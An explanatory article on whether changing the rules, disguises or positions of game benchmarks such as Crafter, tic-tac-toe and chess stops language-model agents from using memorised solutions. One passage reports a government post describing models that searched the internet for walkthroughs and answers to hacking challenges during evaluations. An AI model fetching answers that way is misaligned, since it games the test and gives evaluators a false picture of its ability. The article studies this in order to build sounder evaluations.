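# Changing the rules of simulated environments to resist contamination, and whether it stops agents from using memorised solutions

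## What can an agent remember about a game, and which changes would make the memory useless?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Researchers often test agents in games because a game has a clear aim, scores play automatically and can be run as often as an experiment needs. Popular games have manuals, wikis and walkthroughs, which end up in the training text. An agent that plays such a game well may have worked out what to do, or its model may have memorised the solution during training. Training data is contaminated when it contains material that lets a model score higher on a test without the skill the test should measure. One remedy is to have a program change the rules so that advice written for the published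 game no longer works.

A high or rising score alone cannot show whether an agent is using skill or recall. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of newly designed text games, points out that an agent that improves at a familiar task may have learned a rule from play or recovered one its model already held.

### A small survival game

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a survival game built for research. In a game like this, the player moves around a grid of grassland, forest, lakes and mountains. The player collects wood from trees to build a table, then uses more wood beside the table to make a pickaxe, which can break stone. With stone, the player can build a furnace, which makes it possible to craft iron tools and eventually collect diamonds. Meanwhile, the player grows hungry, thirsty and tired, and more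 zombies appear at night.

The game is the environment, a simulated world that takes an action, such as a step north or an attempt to craft, and returns an observation and a score. Its rules, or mechanics, determine how it responds to each action. For example, making a wood pickaxe uses up one piece of wood and requires a nearby table, according to the rule summary in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a suite of research tools for the game. An instance is one concrete world, with its own map and starting position, under a given set of rules. The program builds each instance from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same lakes and trees. A new seed changes the map but not the rules.

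Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a compact notation for what a designer can vary. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the seed or list of parameters behind a level as a context, c, which enters four functions:

- p(s₀ | c), the distribution of starting states;
- T(s′ | s, a, c), the transition function, which gives the next state s′ after action a in state s;
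- R(s, a, c), the reward;
- φ(o | s, c), the emission function, which turns a state into the observation o that the agent receives.

The set of available actions stays fixed. A new map changes p, a new objective changes R, and a new price or effect changes T. New names or pictures change only φ.

### Move sequences, strategies and mechanics

The narrowest thing a model can store is a fixed sequence of moves for one level, such as four steps left, collect, collect, two steps up. This works wherever the same level comes back and responds in the same way. Hafner notes that the Atari games, for years the standard test in reinforcement learning, are nearly deterministic, so agents can approximately memorise their action sequences. A new map makes the stored sequence useless, which is why Crafter generates one for every episode. But if testers publish one seed and reuse it, the map stays the same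 and the old sequence works again. Half of Li and colleagues' twenty games repeat the same instance at every attempt. The other half change the characters, objects or layout but keep the underlying rule, so an agent has to carry over the rule instead of replaying its earlier moves.

A strategy is more durable. "Wood, table, pickaxe, stone, furnace, and a shelter before dark" works on every map of the standard game, and players tend to write such strategies down. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, mention wikis and walkthroughs as a reason established games make poor tests of adaptation. To make a remembered strategy useless, the designer has to change the objective or the resources each step requires. Suppose the score now counts nights survived instead of tools made, or a table requires thirty pieces of wood, so that darkness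 falls before the player can gather enough. The agent is still right about what trees and tables do, but its order of work is wrong. The size of the change matters less than its effect on the best plan. If a table requires only two more pieces of wood than before, the old strategy still works but takes a little longer.

An agent's strategy depends on its knowledge of the game's mechanics: trees give wood, pickaxes break stone, zombies hurt. This knowledge stays true when the map or objective changes, so the agent can use it to work out a new strategy without experimenting. It becomes false only when the designer changes the effects of actions or objects. In *Mars* (2024), an altered version of Crafter, a wood pickaxe can require a furnace as well as a table. That change alone would leave the agent stuck, because building a furnace takes stone and mining stone takes a pickaxe. The designer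 may give the agent such a rule in its instructions (a stated rule) or leave the agent to find it by acting (a hidden rule). An agent given a stated rule has to follow it despite what it remembers, while an agent facing a hidden rule must first notice that its memory is wrong.

People also struggle with changed mechanics. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, recruited 120 players for each version of a simple platform game. In one version the ladders looked ordinary, but players had to press the up key and then alternate between left and right to climb them. The average time to finish rose from 1.8 to 3.6 minutes, and average deaths rose from 3.3 to 6. The new way of climbing may have taken longer in any case, so the doubling in time is an upper estimate of the delay caused by the false expectation.

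A changed effect also ruins strategies and move sequences, but only those that use the changed object. If saplings become poisonous but nothing needed to get the pickaxe changes, a walkthrough for getting the pickaxe still works. To judge what an alteration has achieved, a designer therefore needs to know which objects the good plans use, not just how many rules changed.

A disguise, which renames or redraws things without changing the rules, makes these memories useless only briefly. If wood is called "florp" and tables are drawn as blue squares, the agent can't use what it remembers about the standard game until it finds that florp comes from tall things and makes blue squares. After that, all of it applies again. Dubey and colleagues measured this delay in people, using another small game. Forty players finished the original in just under a minute, while forty others took about two minutes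 on a version with unfamiliar textures. A reinforcement learning agent needed about four million actions for either version, because it had no prior knowledge that new textures could disrupt.

### What contamination resistance means

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, proposed contamination resistance as a property of benchmarks and gave four criteria for it. A benchmark should (a) assess certain capabilities of language models; (b) change over time so that contamination brings no advantage; (c) keep assessing the same capabilities at the same level of complexity as it changes; and (d) take minimal effort to renew.

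Their example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Any text with any shift makes a new question, but the procedure for answering it never changes. At the end of 2024 they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. With ordinary English words and freedom to reason in writing, the model got 82% of the texts exactly right at a shift of three, the most common version on the web, against 40% at six and 34% at nine. With nonsense words it scored 16%, 20% and 18%. These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the nonsense-word scores still rule out the explanation that longer shifts are simply harder. The advantage at three appeared only with real words, which fits the view that the model had memorised pairs of words and their ciphers. The comparison between shifts exposed this memory. It also means that, on a strict reading,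 the questions with a shift of three fail criterion (b).

The definition suits single questions, but parts of it don't fit environments. Criterion (b) treats contamination as one thing, although an agent may remember a game's maps, strategy or mechanics. A survival game with a new map every time is dynamic in the required sense, and no model could memorise all its maps, yet the strategy and mechanics on the wiki remain valid on every one. Criterion (c) is easy to meet with a cipher, because a shift of six needs the same procedure as a shift of three. In a game, a changed rule can make winning trivial, much harder or impossible, and the changes that make memory least useful are also the most likely to alter the difficulty. Meeting one criterion can therefore make the other harder to meet, which the cipher example doesn't show.

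The definition also leaves out what an agent learns during the test. In a game with hidden rules, learning from one's own actions is the skill being tested, but getting information in other ways is illegitimate. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes models that searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers to hacking challenges. On one set of challenges, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded this way. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classes this as acquired contamination and notes that it belongs to a particular run. Whether it occurs depends on the model and on the harness, the software that passes the model its observations and carries out its actions, so a benchmark's designer cannot rule it out in advance for every user. Altered rules still give some protection,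 because a walkthrough of the standard game misleads an agent that fetches it, at least until someone publishes one for the altered game.

### When stored knowledge is a skill

Knowing that fire burns is part of competence in nearly every setting, and an agent that had to relearn it by touching each fire would be a poor one. Human players also rely heavily on general knowledge, such as what keys and spikes do, and nobody would call that cheating. When Dubey and colleagues hid every visual clue to what the objects in their main platform game were and how they behaved, the average time to finish rose from 1.8 to 20 minutes and deaths from 3.3 to 40.

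Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach a score by some route other than the capability the score is claimed to show. The same memory can therefore be legitimate under one claim and contaminating under another. If the claim is that an agent plays Crafter well, everything on the Crafter wiki counts as legitimate preparation. If the claim is that the agent can plan when resources are scarce, it may know what a table does, but a memorised sequence of steps would contaminate the result. If the claim is that the agent can learn how an unfamiliar world works, knowing the mechanics beforehand would contaminate the result too.

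*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that performance at a task is the right measure if and only if the goal is to do that task. It fails as a measure of general ability, because enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce almost any level of skill at a given task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), an interactive test that grew out of this argument, allows what it calls core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. It excludes letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", and its games are meant to avoid resembling existing ones. Where to draw this boundary is a judgement, and another designer could defensibly allow pictures of keys.

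Legitimate preparation can still make a comparison unfair. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 language models, all now old. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 beat earlier ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by about 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on each type of task, the gap disappeared. The newer models had apparently done better because they had practised more, not because they were better at learning.

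Unlike familiarity with one test, a skill carries over to similar tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) trained models on reworded versions of test questions. Accuracy on other, unseen questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, but most of the gain did not transfer to conceptually similar benchmarks. By analogy, an agent that has learned to manage scarce resources should do better in a new survival game, while one that has learned only Crafter should not.

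### Two questions for any altered game

Did the memory stop helping, and can the scores still be compared? Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, turned both questions into measurements for written tests. Let D be the original test and D′ the updated one, M a model that has never seen D, and M′ the same model after training on D. R(M, D) lists which questions M answers correctly, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists disagree. Then:

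Resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

An updated test has high resistance if having seen the old test makes no difference to a model's results on the new one. It has high fidelity if an uncontaminated model passes and fails the same items in both. Leaving a test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but possibly poor resistance, while replacing a mathematics test with a history test gives good resistance but poor fidelity. Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of updating five benchmarks on ten models. None was significantly more resistant than no update across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. But 16 of the 20 kept the meaning of the questions, by paraphrasing them, translating them or reordering the answers, so the result is only weak evidence about changing the rules.

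The formulas are also harder to apply to altered games. H counts a lost point the same as a gained one, but in an altered game old knowledge may do harm. An agent that remembers the standard recipe wastes its wood, while one that knows less experiments and succeeds. Low resistance would then mean that remembering the old rules hurts performance, and the ranking would favour models that know less. Fidelity is a separate problem, because a level under new rules has no exact counterpart under the old ones. Testers need another reason to treat 60 points in the altered game as equal to 60 points in the standard one.

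## Does disguising a known game, or changing its positions, stop models from using what they remember?

To show that an alteration blocked a model's memory of a game, testers first need some evidence that the model remembered it. Most companies keep their training data private, so researchers have to question the model itself, for example by asking it to recite the game's script or name the game from a picture.

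### Finding out what a model knows

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) checked two of their six well-known video games for memorisation. For *Super Mario Bros.*, they shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order, 15 times each. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 31% against 9% for random ordering, and the models mostly got only the first and last frames right. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the game. The correlation was 0.71 in size (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but with only six models it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The test also can't easily distinguish remembering the level from reading the images, because a model that sees Mario further along can guess that the frame came later.

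The results were clearer for the second game, *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama in which the player, a defence lawyer, looks for contradictions in witnesses' testimony. Fans have put transcripts online. Hu and colleagues asked models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases, then used Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of texts, to rate how close each attempt came to the real script. The attempts by o3 scored 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Each scored only about 0.6 against the other case's script, so o3 was not just producing generic courtroom dialogue. By contrast, when o3 was asked to describe the first level of *Super Mario*, its description scored 0.75 against a wiki's text for that level and also 0.75 against the text for the next one, so the score does not show that o3 remembered the first level.

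Across eleven models, those that came closer to the *Ace Attorney* script also scored higher (correlation 0.77). The researchers then disguised the game by replacing the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and by paraphrasing the background and the key contradictions. At the same time, they told the models to forget the game and to explain the cause, evidence and effect behind each action. In a six-model comparison, the correlation between similarity to the script and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant.

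Hu and colleagues conclude that the correlation disappeared. But 0.62 is still substantial, and six models are too few to rule out chance as the reason it fell from 0.87. Even if the fall was real, the new instructions, rather than the new names, could have caused it. Stronger models may also be better at both reciting scripts and finding contradictions, so the two scores could rise together even if no model used its memory while playing.

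Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FlashAdventure*, a benchmark of 34 old browser adventure games, instead asked two models ten questions about five of the games. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave partly right answers to three. One of GPT-4o's answers correctly placed a boy and a newspaper in a street scene, but suggested buying the paper from a shop when the player has to get it from the boy. Some of the questions are much better evidence of memory than others, because a model that has never seen the game might well guess that a player can enter a tent, but couldn't guess the four-digit code to a padlock. Ten questions can reveal that a model remembers a game, but they are too few to show that it doesn't.

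A quicker check is to see whether a model recognises games from screenshots. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, built twelve new games and showed a representative model screenshots of them and of games from three older benchmarks. The model described the mechanics of every game from the older benchmarks. It named all the games in lmgame-Bench and in Orak, another collection of popular games, and two thirds of those in BALROG. It named none of the twelve new games but described the mechanics of half.

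Because those games were new, the model must have inferred their mechanics from the pictures and its knowledge of similar games. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers a particular game, but it does show that the model can start a completely new game already knowing much of what is relevant.

### Knowing a solution and carrying it out

A model may recite a game's solution and still fail to carry it out. Ahn and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, a term from BALROG. GPT-4o, for instance, partly answered their question about the tent but did not act on that knowledge when it played. In a larger example from *Ace Attorney*, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the script about equally well, but o1 scored 26 in the game and Claude scored 6.

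Giving an agent the solution tests the gap between knowing what to do and doing it more directly, because researchers don't have to guess what the model remembers. Ahn and colleagues tried this in two games, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from a walkthrough whenever it stopped making progress. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the agent reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, but reached all of them in 758 turns with hints. In an escape-room game, it failed to reach even the first milestone although the hints told it what to do. One of the first steps was to look at the pattern of some books on a shelf and click the same pattern on a computer.

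The gap between remembering a game and using that memory in play makes scores harder to interpret. A low score in the standard game doesn't show that the model has no memory of it, since the agent may have failed to read the screen or click correctly. If the agent never managed to use its memory, a disguise could block that memory completely without changing the score. Researchers therefore need evidence that the model's knowledge affects its play, as well as evidence that it knows the game.

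### Tic-tac-toe as a number game

Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9. Each number can go to only one player, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This looks like an arithmetic game, but it is tic-tac-toe. The link is the magic square, an arrangement in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals of this square. Taking a number is the same as marking its cell, and holding three that add up to 15 is the same as getting three in a row.

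Every piece of tic-tac-toe advice therefore has an equivalent in the number game, and an agent that sees the connection can use everything it remembers about tic-tac-toe. For example, a player whose opponent opens in the centre should reply in a corner, because an edge loses. In the number game the centre is 5, the corners are the even numbers and the edges are the other odd numbers, so the advice becomes "answer 5 with an even number". If the second player answers with 7 instead, the first player takes 2, threatening 2 + 5 + 8, and the second has to take 8. The first player then takes 4, which threatens both 4 + 5 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 9, and the second can block only one of them.

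Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine models on the standard game and four disguises. The mildest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. The second was the number game, and the third added 5 to every number in it, so players picked from 6 to 14 and needed a total of 30. In the fourth, players claimed jump lengths from 1 to 9 and tried to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

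Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and left out positions where every legal move was optimal. They also counted how many summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table shows the percentage of optimal moves, followed in some entries by the percentage of summaries that named the game.

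| Model | Standard game | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 / 93.1 | 78.5 / 42.4 | 84.4 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 / 92.2 | 99.1 / 25.6 | 70.3 / 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 / 95.1 | 77.9 / 53.9 | 83.5 / 73.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 / 58.8 | 97.1 / 58.1 | 95.3 / 85.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 / 83.1 | 99.5 / 41.4 | 100 / 75.6 |
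| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 / 99.6 | 98.6 / 63.3 | 72.1 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 / 58.0 | 99.5 / 43.5 | 99.1 / 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 82.7 | 100 / 97.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 / 91.0 | 93.7 / 27.7 | 95.9 / 76.4 |

All nine models did at least as well in the plain number game as in the standard game. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the magic square being a famous puzzle in its own right, so the disguise was probably in the training data too. Adding 5 to every number made recognition less common, but only GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS played much worse. The river story lowered the results of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen by more than 20 percentage points each and barely affected the strongest models. Familiarity did not guarantee good play. In the standard game, GPT-5 nano lost 22 of its 100 games, although either player can always force a draw.

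Rada and Lisý could not rule out memory, because a model that recognises the game can use the strategies it has stored. Their recognition rates are also minimums, since a model may recognise the game without mentioning it. They nevertheless argue that faulty memories don't explain the mistakes, because play should then change when the model stops recognising the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its summaries in the sum-to-30 version and still chose an optimal move 99% of the time.

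This is reasonable evidence that the model can play well without naming the game, but weaker evidence that it can play well without remembering the game. The same model did much worse in the river story, where it named the game slightly less often. Comparing different versions mixes the effect of recognising the game with the difficulty of understanding each disguise. A more direct test would use a single version and compare a model's moves when it named the game with its moves when it did not. Even then, a good move could come from memory or from working through the possible replies, because tic-tac-toe is small enough to solve that way.

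All nine models did write more for each move when the game was disguised as the river story than when it was in its standard form. GPT-5.4 went from about 800 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to about 3,600, while its play stayed close to perfect. A limit on how much a model can write might therefore lower its score on a disguised game, and testers could mistake slow translation for a lack of skill.

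Some knowledge remains especially useful when a game is disguised. Rada and Lisý also tested a version of Nim in which players take stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. Players can play perfectly using a short calculation on the pile sizes, so a model that has learned the calculation can use it from any starting position, whatever the game's parts are called. One disguise turned the piles into light bulbs that players dim, and most models stayed close to perfect. The largest drop, from 98% to 92% optimal moves for GPT-OSS, came in a version where players added stones up to a target instead of removing them.

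### Familiar rules, unfamiliar chess positions

Testers can also keep the game's appearance and rules and start play somewhere unfamiliar. Chess suits this approach because players have analysed its openings for centuries, while most of its roughly 10⁴³ possible positions have never come up in a recorded game. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

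- *Familiar* positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- *Nearby* positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start. The researchers threw out any that appeared in the database.
- *Random* positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares, again with no match in the database.

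Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. To grade it, the researchers used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. If E is Stockfish's evaluation from the mover's side, in hundredths of a pawn, then

loss = min(max(0, E before the move − E after it), 1000).

A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one with a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves, then the average loss.

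| Model and setting | Familiar | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 / 648 | 82.4 / 893 | 95.8 / 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 / 175 | 28.0 / 514 | 67.6 / 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 / 56 | 21.0 / 441 | 65.0 / 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 / 9 | 0.0 / 70 | 12.4 / 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 / 14 | 8.2 / 207 | 51.6 / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 / 35 | 17.0 / 434 | 72.0 / 830 |

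The GPT rows use each move's start and end squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern with either format.

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Part of the rise in average loss comes from the penalty for illegal moves, so Pleiss and colleagues also looked at legal moves alone and divided each model's loss by that of a player choosing legal moves at random. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about four times better than the random player in familiar positions, but in the random positions neither it nor the older GPT models did any better.

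Weaker moves in unfamiliar positions would not prove that the models had relied on memory, since those positions may also be harder. Pleiss and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw human games, as a reference player. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 in one set of positions to 54 in another. Leela is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because its training may also have made some kinds of position more familiar than others. They had no human players to compare with.

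They put more weight on the illegal moves. Pieces move by the same rules in every position, so a player who knows the rules should perhaps slow down on a strange board but not start breaking them. This is a good argument, but the random positions complicate it. In 54% of them the side to move was in check and had to respond immediately, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. The positions with check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves in the random set. Even without check, every model made more illegal moves in random positions than in nearby ones, but the difference was smaller. For GPT-4o the rate rose from 33% to 52%.

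A 1,024-token limit on answers also affected Claude's result. On random positions, 40% of its answers hit the limit because the model had started reasoning in writing instead of giving a move in the required format. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54%, not 72%, although the remaining positions may not be typical.

The step from familiar to nearby positions is the cleaner comparison, because both sets have nearly all the pieces on the board and check is rare in both. Even so, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning went from 3% illegal moves in familiar positions to 21% in nearby ones. Random play produces messier positions than good play, so familiarity may not explain the whole increase, but a model that applied the rules reliably would not have shown such an increase.

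More reasoning removed most of the problem. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in nearby positions. In random positions, it made illegal moves about 22% of the time when in check and about 1% of the time otherwise. It used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each extra token brought a smaller relative improvement in less familiar positions. But they also found that reasoning reduced the average loss by 85% in nearby positions and by 77% in familiar ones, which is hard to explain if it mostly helps models retrieve known moves.

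Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 in autumn 2025 and the Gemini and Claude models in March 2026, using only the lowest reasoning settings for Gemini and Claude. The high rates of illegal moves come from models that answered almost immediately. Agents often reason at length before acting, so GPT-5's results with moderate reasoning are a better guide to how they would perform. OpenAI has since replaced that model, however, so even those results may not apply to current agents.

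### What remains true when the rules stay the same

A model's score may fall after a disguise because the model can no longer use what it remembers, or because it has trouble reading the new version. Testers can separate these explanations by trying both versions on a player that has no memory of the game. Dubey and colleagues' learning agent needed as many actions with new textures as with the old ones, so the textures had not made the game itself harder. For a language model, a tester could disguise a newly invented game in the same way. If the score drops as much there as in the famous game, the loss of memory is probably not the reason. A tester could also tell the model that the river story is tic-tac-toe, since any drop that remains cannot come from a failure to recognise the game.

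An unchanged score is harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the game despite the disguise, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in most of its games, or it may have worked out its moves without needing memory. Questioning the model afterwards gives only a minimum for how often it recognised the game.

New positions give firmer evidence about whether a model is replaying stored games, which is the narrowest kind of memory. A model that plays well from boards nobody has recorded can't be doing that, although a developer could still prepare it by training it on many generated levels. But the model can still use everything it knows about how knights move, when to trade pieces and why the king needs protection, which applies equally on a random board. New positions may therefore suit a test of planning, but a test of learning unfamiliar rules has to change what the pieces do, and swapping the starting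 pieces in chess doesn't do this.

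## How can a program change a game's rules and keep it playable?

A program can change a game's rules by picking new ones at random, but most random sets of rules leave the player unable to get started. *Mars*, the altered version of Crafter, is a useful case because its designers published how they change the rules and keep the game playable, along with the complete rules of seven altered worlds.

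### The standard game in more detail

Crafter's world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the nine-by-seven area around it. Trees grow in grassland. The mountains contain coal, iron, diamonds and lava, as well as caves where skeletons shoot arrows. The player has levels for health, food, water and rest, each with a maximum of nine. When food, water or rest runs out, health begins to fall. The episode ends when health reaches zero, when the player steps into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

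At each step the player chooses one of 17 actions. Four of them move the player, one sleeps and one does nothing. Four place a stone, table, furnace or sapling, and six make a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron. The remaining action, "do", works on whatever the player is facing: it chops a tree, hits a zombie or drinks from a lake. If the player lacks the right tool or materials, nothing happens.

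The aim is to unlock 22 achievements:

- collect wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and a drink;
- place a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant;
- make a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron;
- eat a cow and a plant, defeat a zombie and a skeleton, and wake up after sleeping.

An agent gets one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses a tenth of a point with each point of health. Hafner also defined a score that rewards rare achievements. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which an agent unlocks achievement i, then

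score = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

Collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes rather than none adds about 13 times as much to the sum as collecting wood in 95% of episodes rather than 90%. Five human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, averaged 14.3 points over 100 games and scored 50.5%. They unlocked everything in only five games. They collected a diamond in 12% of games and ate a plant, which they first had to grow and protect, in 8%.

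### What the program changes

The designers of *Mars* sorted the rules into terrain, survival and task dependencies.

The program randomly chooses what terrain surrounds each material, whether the player can walk on that material, and whether doing so restores health, causes harm or kills. One of the published worlds moves coal into grassland and iron into sand. In another, stepping on coal kills the player, wading through water restores health, and lava is a solid obstacle.

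The survival rules cover creatures, plants and drinks. The program sets at random whether the player can eat a creature and how eating it affects health, food and thirst. It also sets whether the creature moves, approaches, shoots or does damage at close range. In the published world that changes only these rules, cows are inedible and shoot arrows, while zombies are harmless and good to eat. Drinking lava raises the food level and lowers the water level.

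Task dependencies specify what each block yields, which tool the player needs to mine it, what remains on the square afterwards, and the materials needed to build a table or furnace. The program can shuffle the yields completely, so that a block that looks like coal gives stone. In a milder version, minerals still yield themselves and only trees and grass give something unexpected. A third version adds a 10% chance of a second item. The table below compares standard Crafter, using the material requirements listed in *Mars*, with the published world that changes only task dependencies.

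| Item | Standard game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Trees, by hand | Grass, by hand |
| Diamond | Diamond blocks, iron pickaxe | Stone blocks, by hand |
| Table | 2 wood | 2 diamonds |
| Coal | Coal blocks, wood pickaxe | Diamond blocks, by hand |
| Iron | Iron blocks, stone pickaxe | Coal blocks, wood pickaxe |
| Stone | Stone blocks, wood pickaxe | Trees, iron pickaxe |
| Furnace | 4 stone | 4 iron |
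| Sapling | Grass, by hand (10% chance) | Iron blocks, stone pickaxe (10% chance) |

Almost none of a standard Crafter walkthrough works under the changed rules. Its first step is to chop down a tree, which now achieves nothing until the player has an iron pickaxe. Trees now yield stone, so the player has to make the iron pickaxe before the stone one. The player can pick up a diamond within moments, but has no chance of getting a sapling, which comes from grass in the standard game, until they have all three pickaxes.

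The program keeps each tool's ingredients the same. A wood pickaxe still takes one piece of wood, and an iron pickaxe takes wood, coal and iron. The program can change whether the player needs a furnace nearby as well as a table. This is supposed to depend on whether the material burns, but the published worlds aren't consistent. In the world shown in the table, wood burns, yet the player needs only a table to make a wood pickaxe.

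### Finding a deadlock

The designers' first restriction is that the program can only give existing objects new effects, not add new objects. Every item must have at least one source, and every tool must have a use. The 22 achievements also stay, so that every world has the same maximum score, though they needed some adjustment. The instructions for agents in *Mars* list "kill cow" where Crafter has "eat cow", presumably because cows are inedible in some worlds.

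These conditions don't prevent circular recipes. Suppose the program draws these rules for a small game in which the goal is a diamond:

| To get | The player needs |
|---|---|
| Stone | A stone block, mined by hand |
| Table | 2 stone |
| Wood | A tree, mined with a wood pickaxe |
| Wood pickaxe | 1 wood and a nearby table |
| Diamond | A diamond block, mined with a wood pickaxe |

Every item has a source and the pickaxe has a use, but nobody can win. To detect this, *Mars* uses an and-or tree, a diagram of what each goal depends on. At an "and" point the player needs everything listed below it, such as both wood and a table. At an "or" point any one of the entries will do, such as two different blocks that both yield wood. A depth-first search starts at the goal and follows one branch down until it reaches something the player can get with bare hands, or fails, before it tries the next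 branch. On the rules above it runs like this:

```
diamond
└─ wood pickaxe  (needs all of these)
   ├─ table
   │  └─ 2 stone: by hand, possible
   └─ wood  (needs any one of these)
      └─ tree
         └─ wood pickaxe: already on this branch, fail
```

The search shows that making a wood pickaxe requires wood, and collecting wood requires a wood pickaxe. Wood has no other source, so the player can't make the pickaxe or get the diamond.

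A program could repair this by letting the player chop trees by hand, but that restores the standard rule and makes the old walkthrough partly right again. Another repair is to let grass yield wood when the player pulls it up by hand. The "wood" entry then has two branches. The tree still fails, the grass succeeds, and one success is enough. The player can now reach the goal as follows:

1. Mine two stone blocks by hand.
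2. Place the table, using both stones.
3. Pull up grass to get one piece of wood.
4. Make a wood pickaxe beside the table.
5. Mine a diamond block.

Another option is to discard the broken set of rules and draw a new one. This is slower, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of repair. For example, a program that always fixed deadlocks by restoring a standard rule would produce worlds more like the standard game than its designer intended.

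One rule change may need another to keep the game playable, as with the first section's example, where a wood pickaxe requires a furnace. In the published world with this rule, building a furnace takes four iron, which the player can collect by hand.

### Reaching the materials, and having enough of them

Recipes that work on paper can still fail on a map. In this one, P is the player, S is stone, D is diamond and the dots are grass:

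```
. . . . . . .
. D D D D D .
. D S S S D .
. D D D D D .
. . . P . . .
```

If a ring of diamonds separates the player from the stone and the player can't walk over diamonds, the stone is out of reach. The player needs stone to make a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to break through the diamonds. *Mars* describes a program that catches such cases by considering together the recipes, where materials are placed and which squares the player can cross. A program could do this by marking every square the player can walk to, working out which tools the player can make from the materials next to those squares, treating any block those tools can remove as open, and repeating until nothing new opens up. In this example, the marking would stop at the diamonds.

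The world must also contain enough of each material the player needs. The small game has three stones, which is plenty, but if a table required five, the player would run out. Counting the materials on the starting map isn't enough, because mining can create new ones. In one published world, a mined stone block turns into a diamond block, and a mined diamond block turns into water. The designers therefore wrote a program that simulates unlocking all the achievements and checks whether the materials run out.

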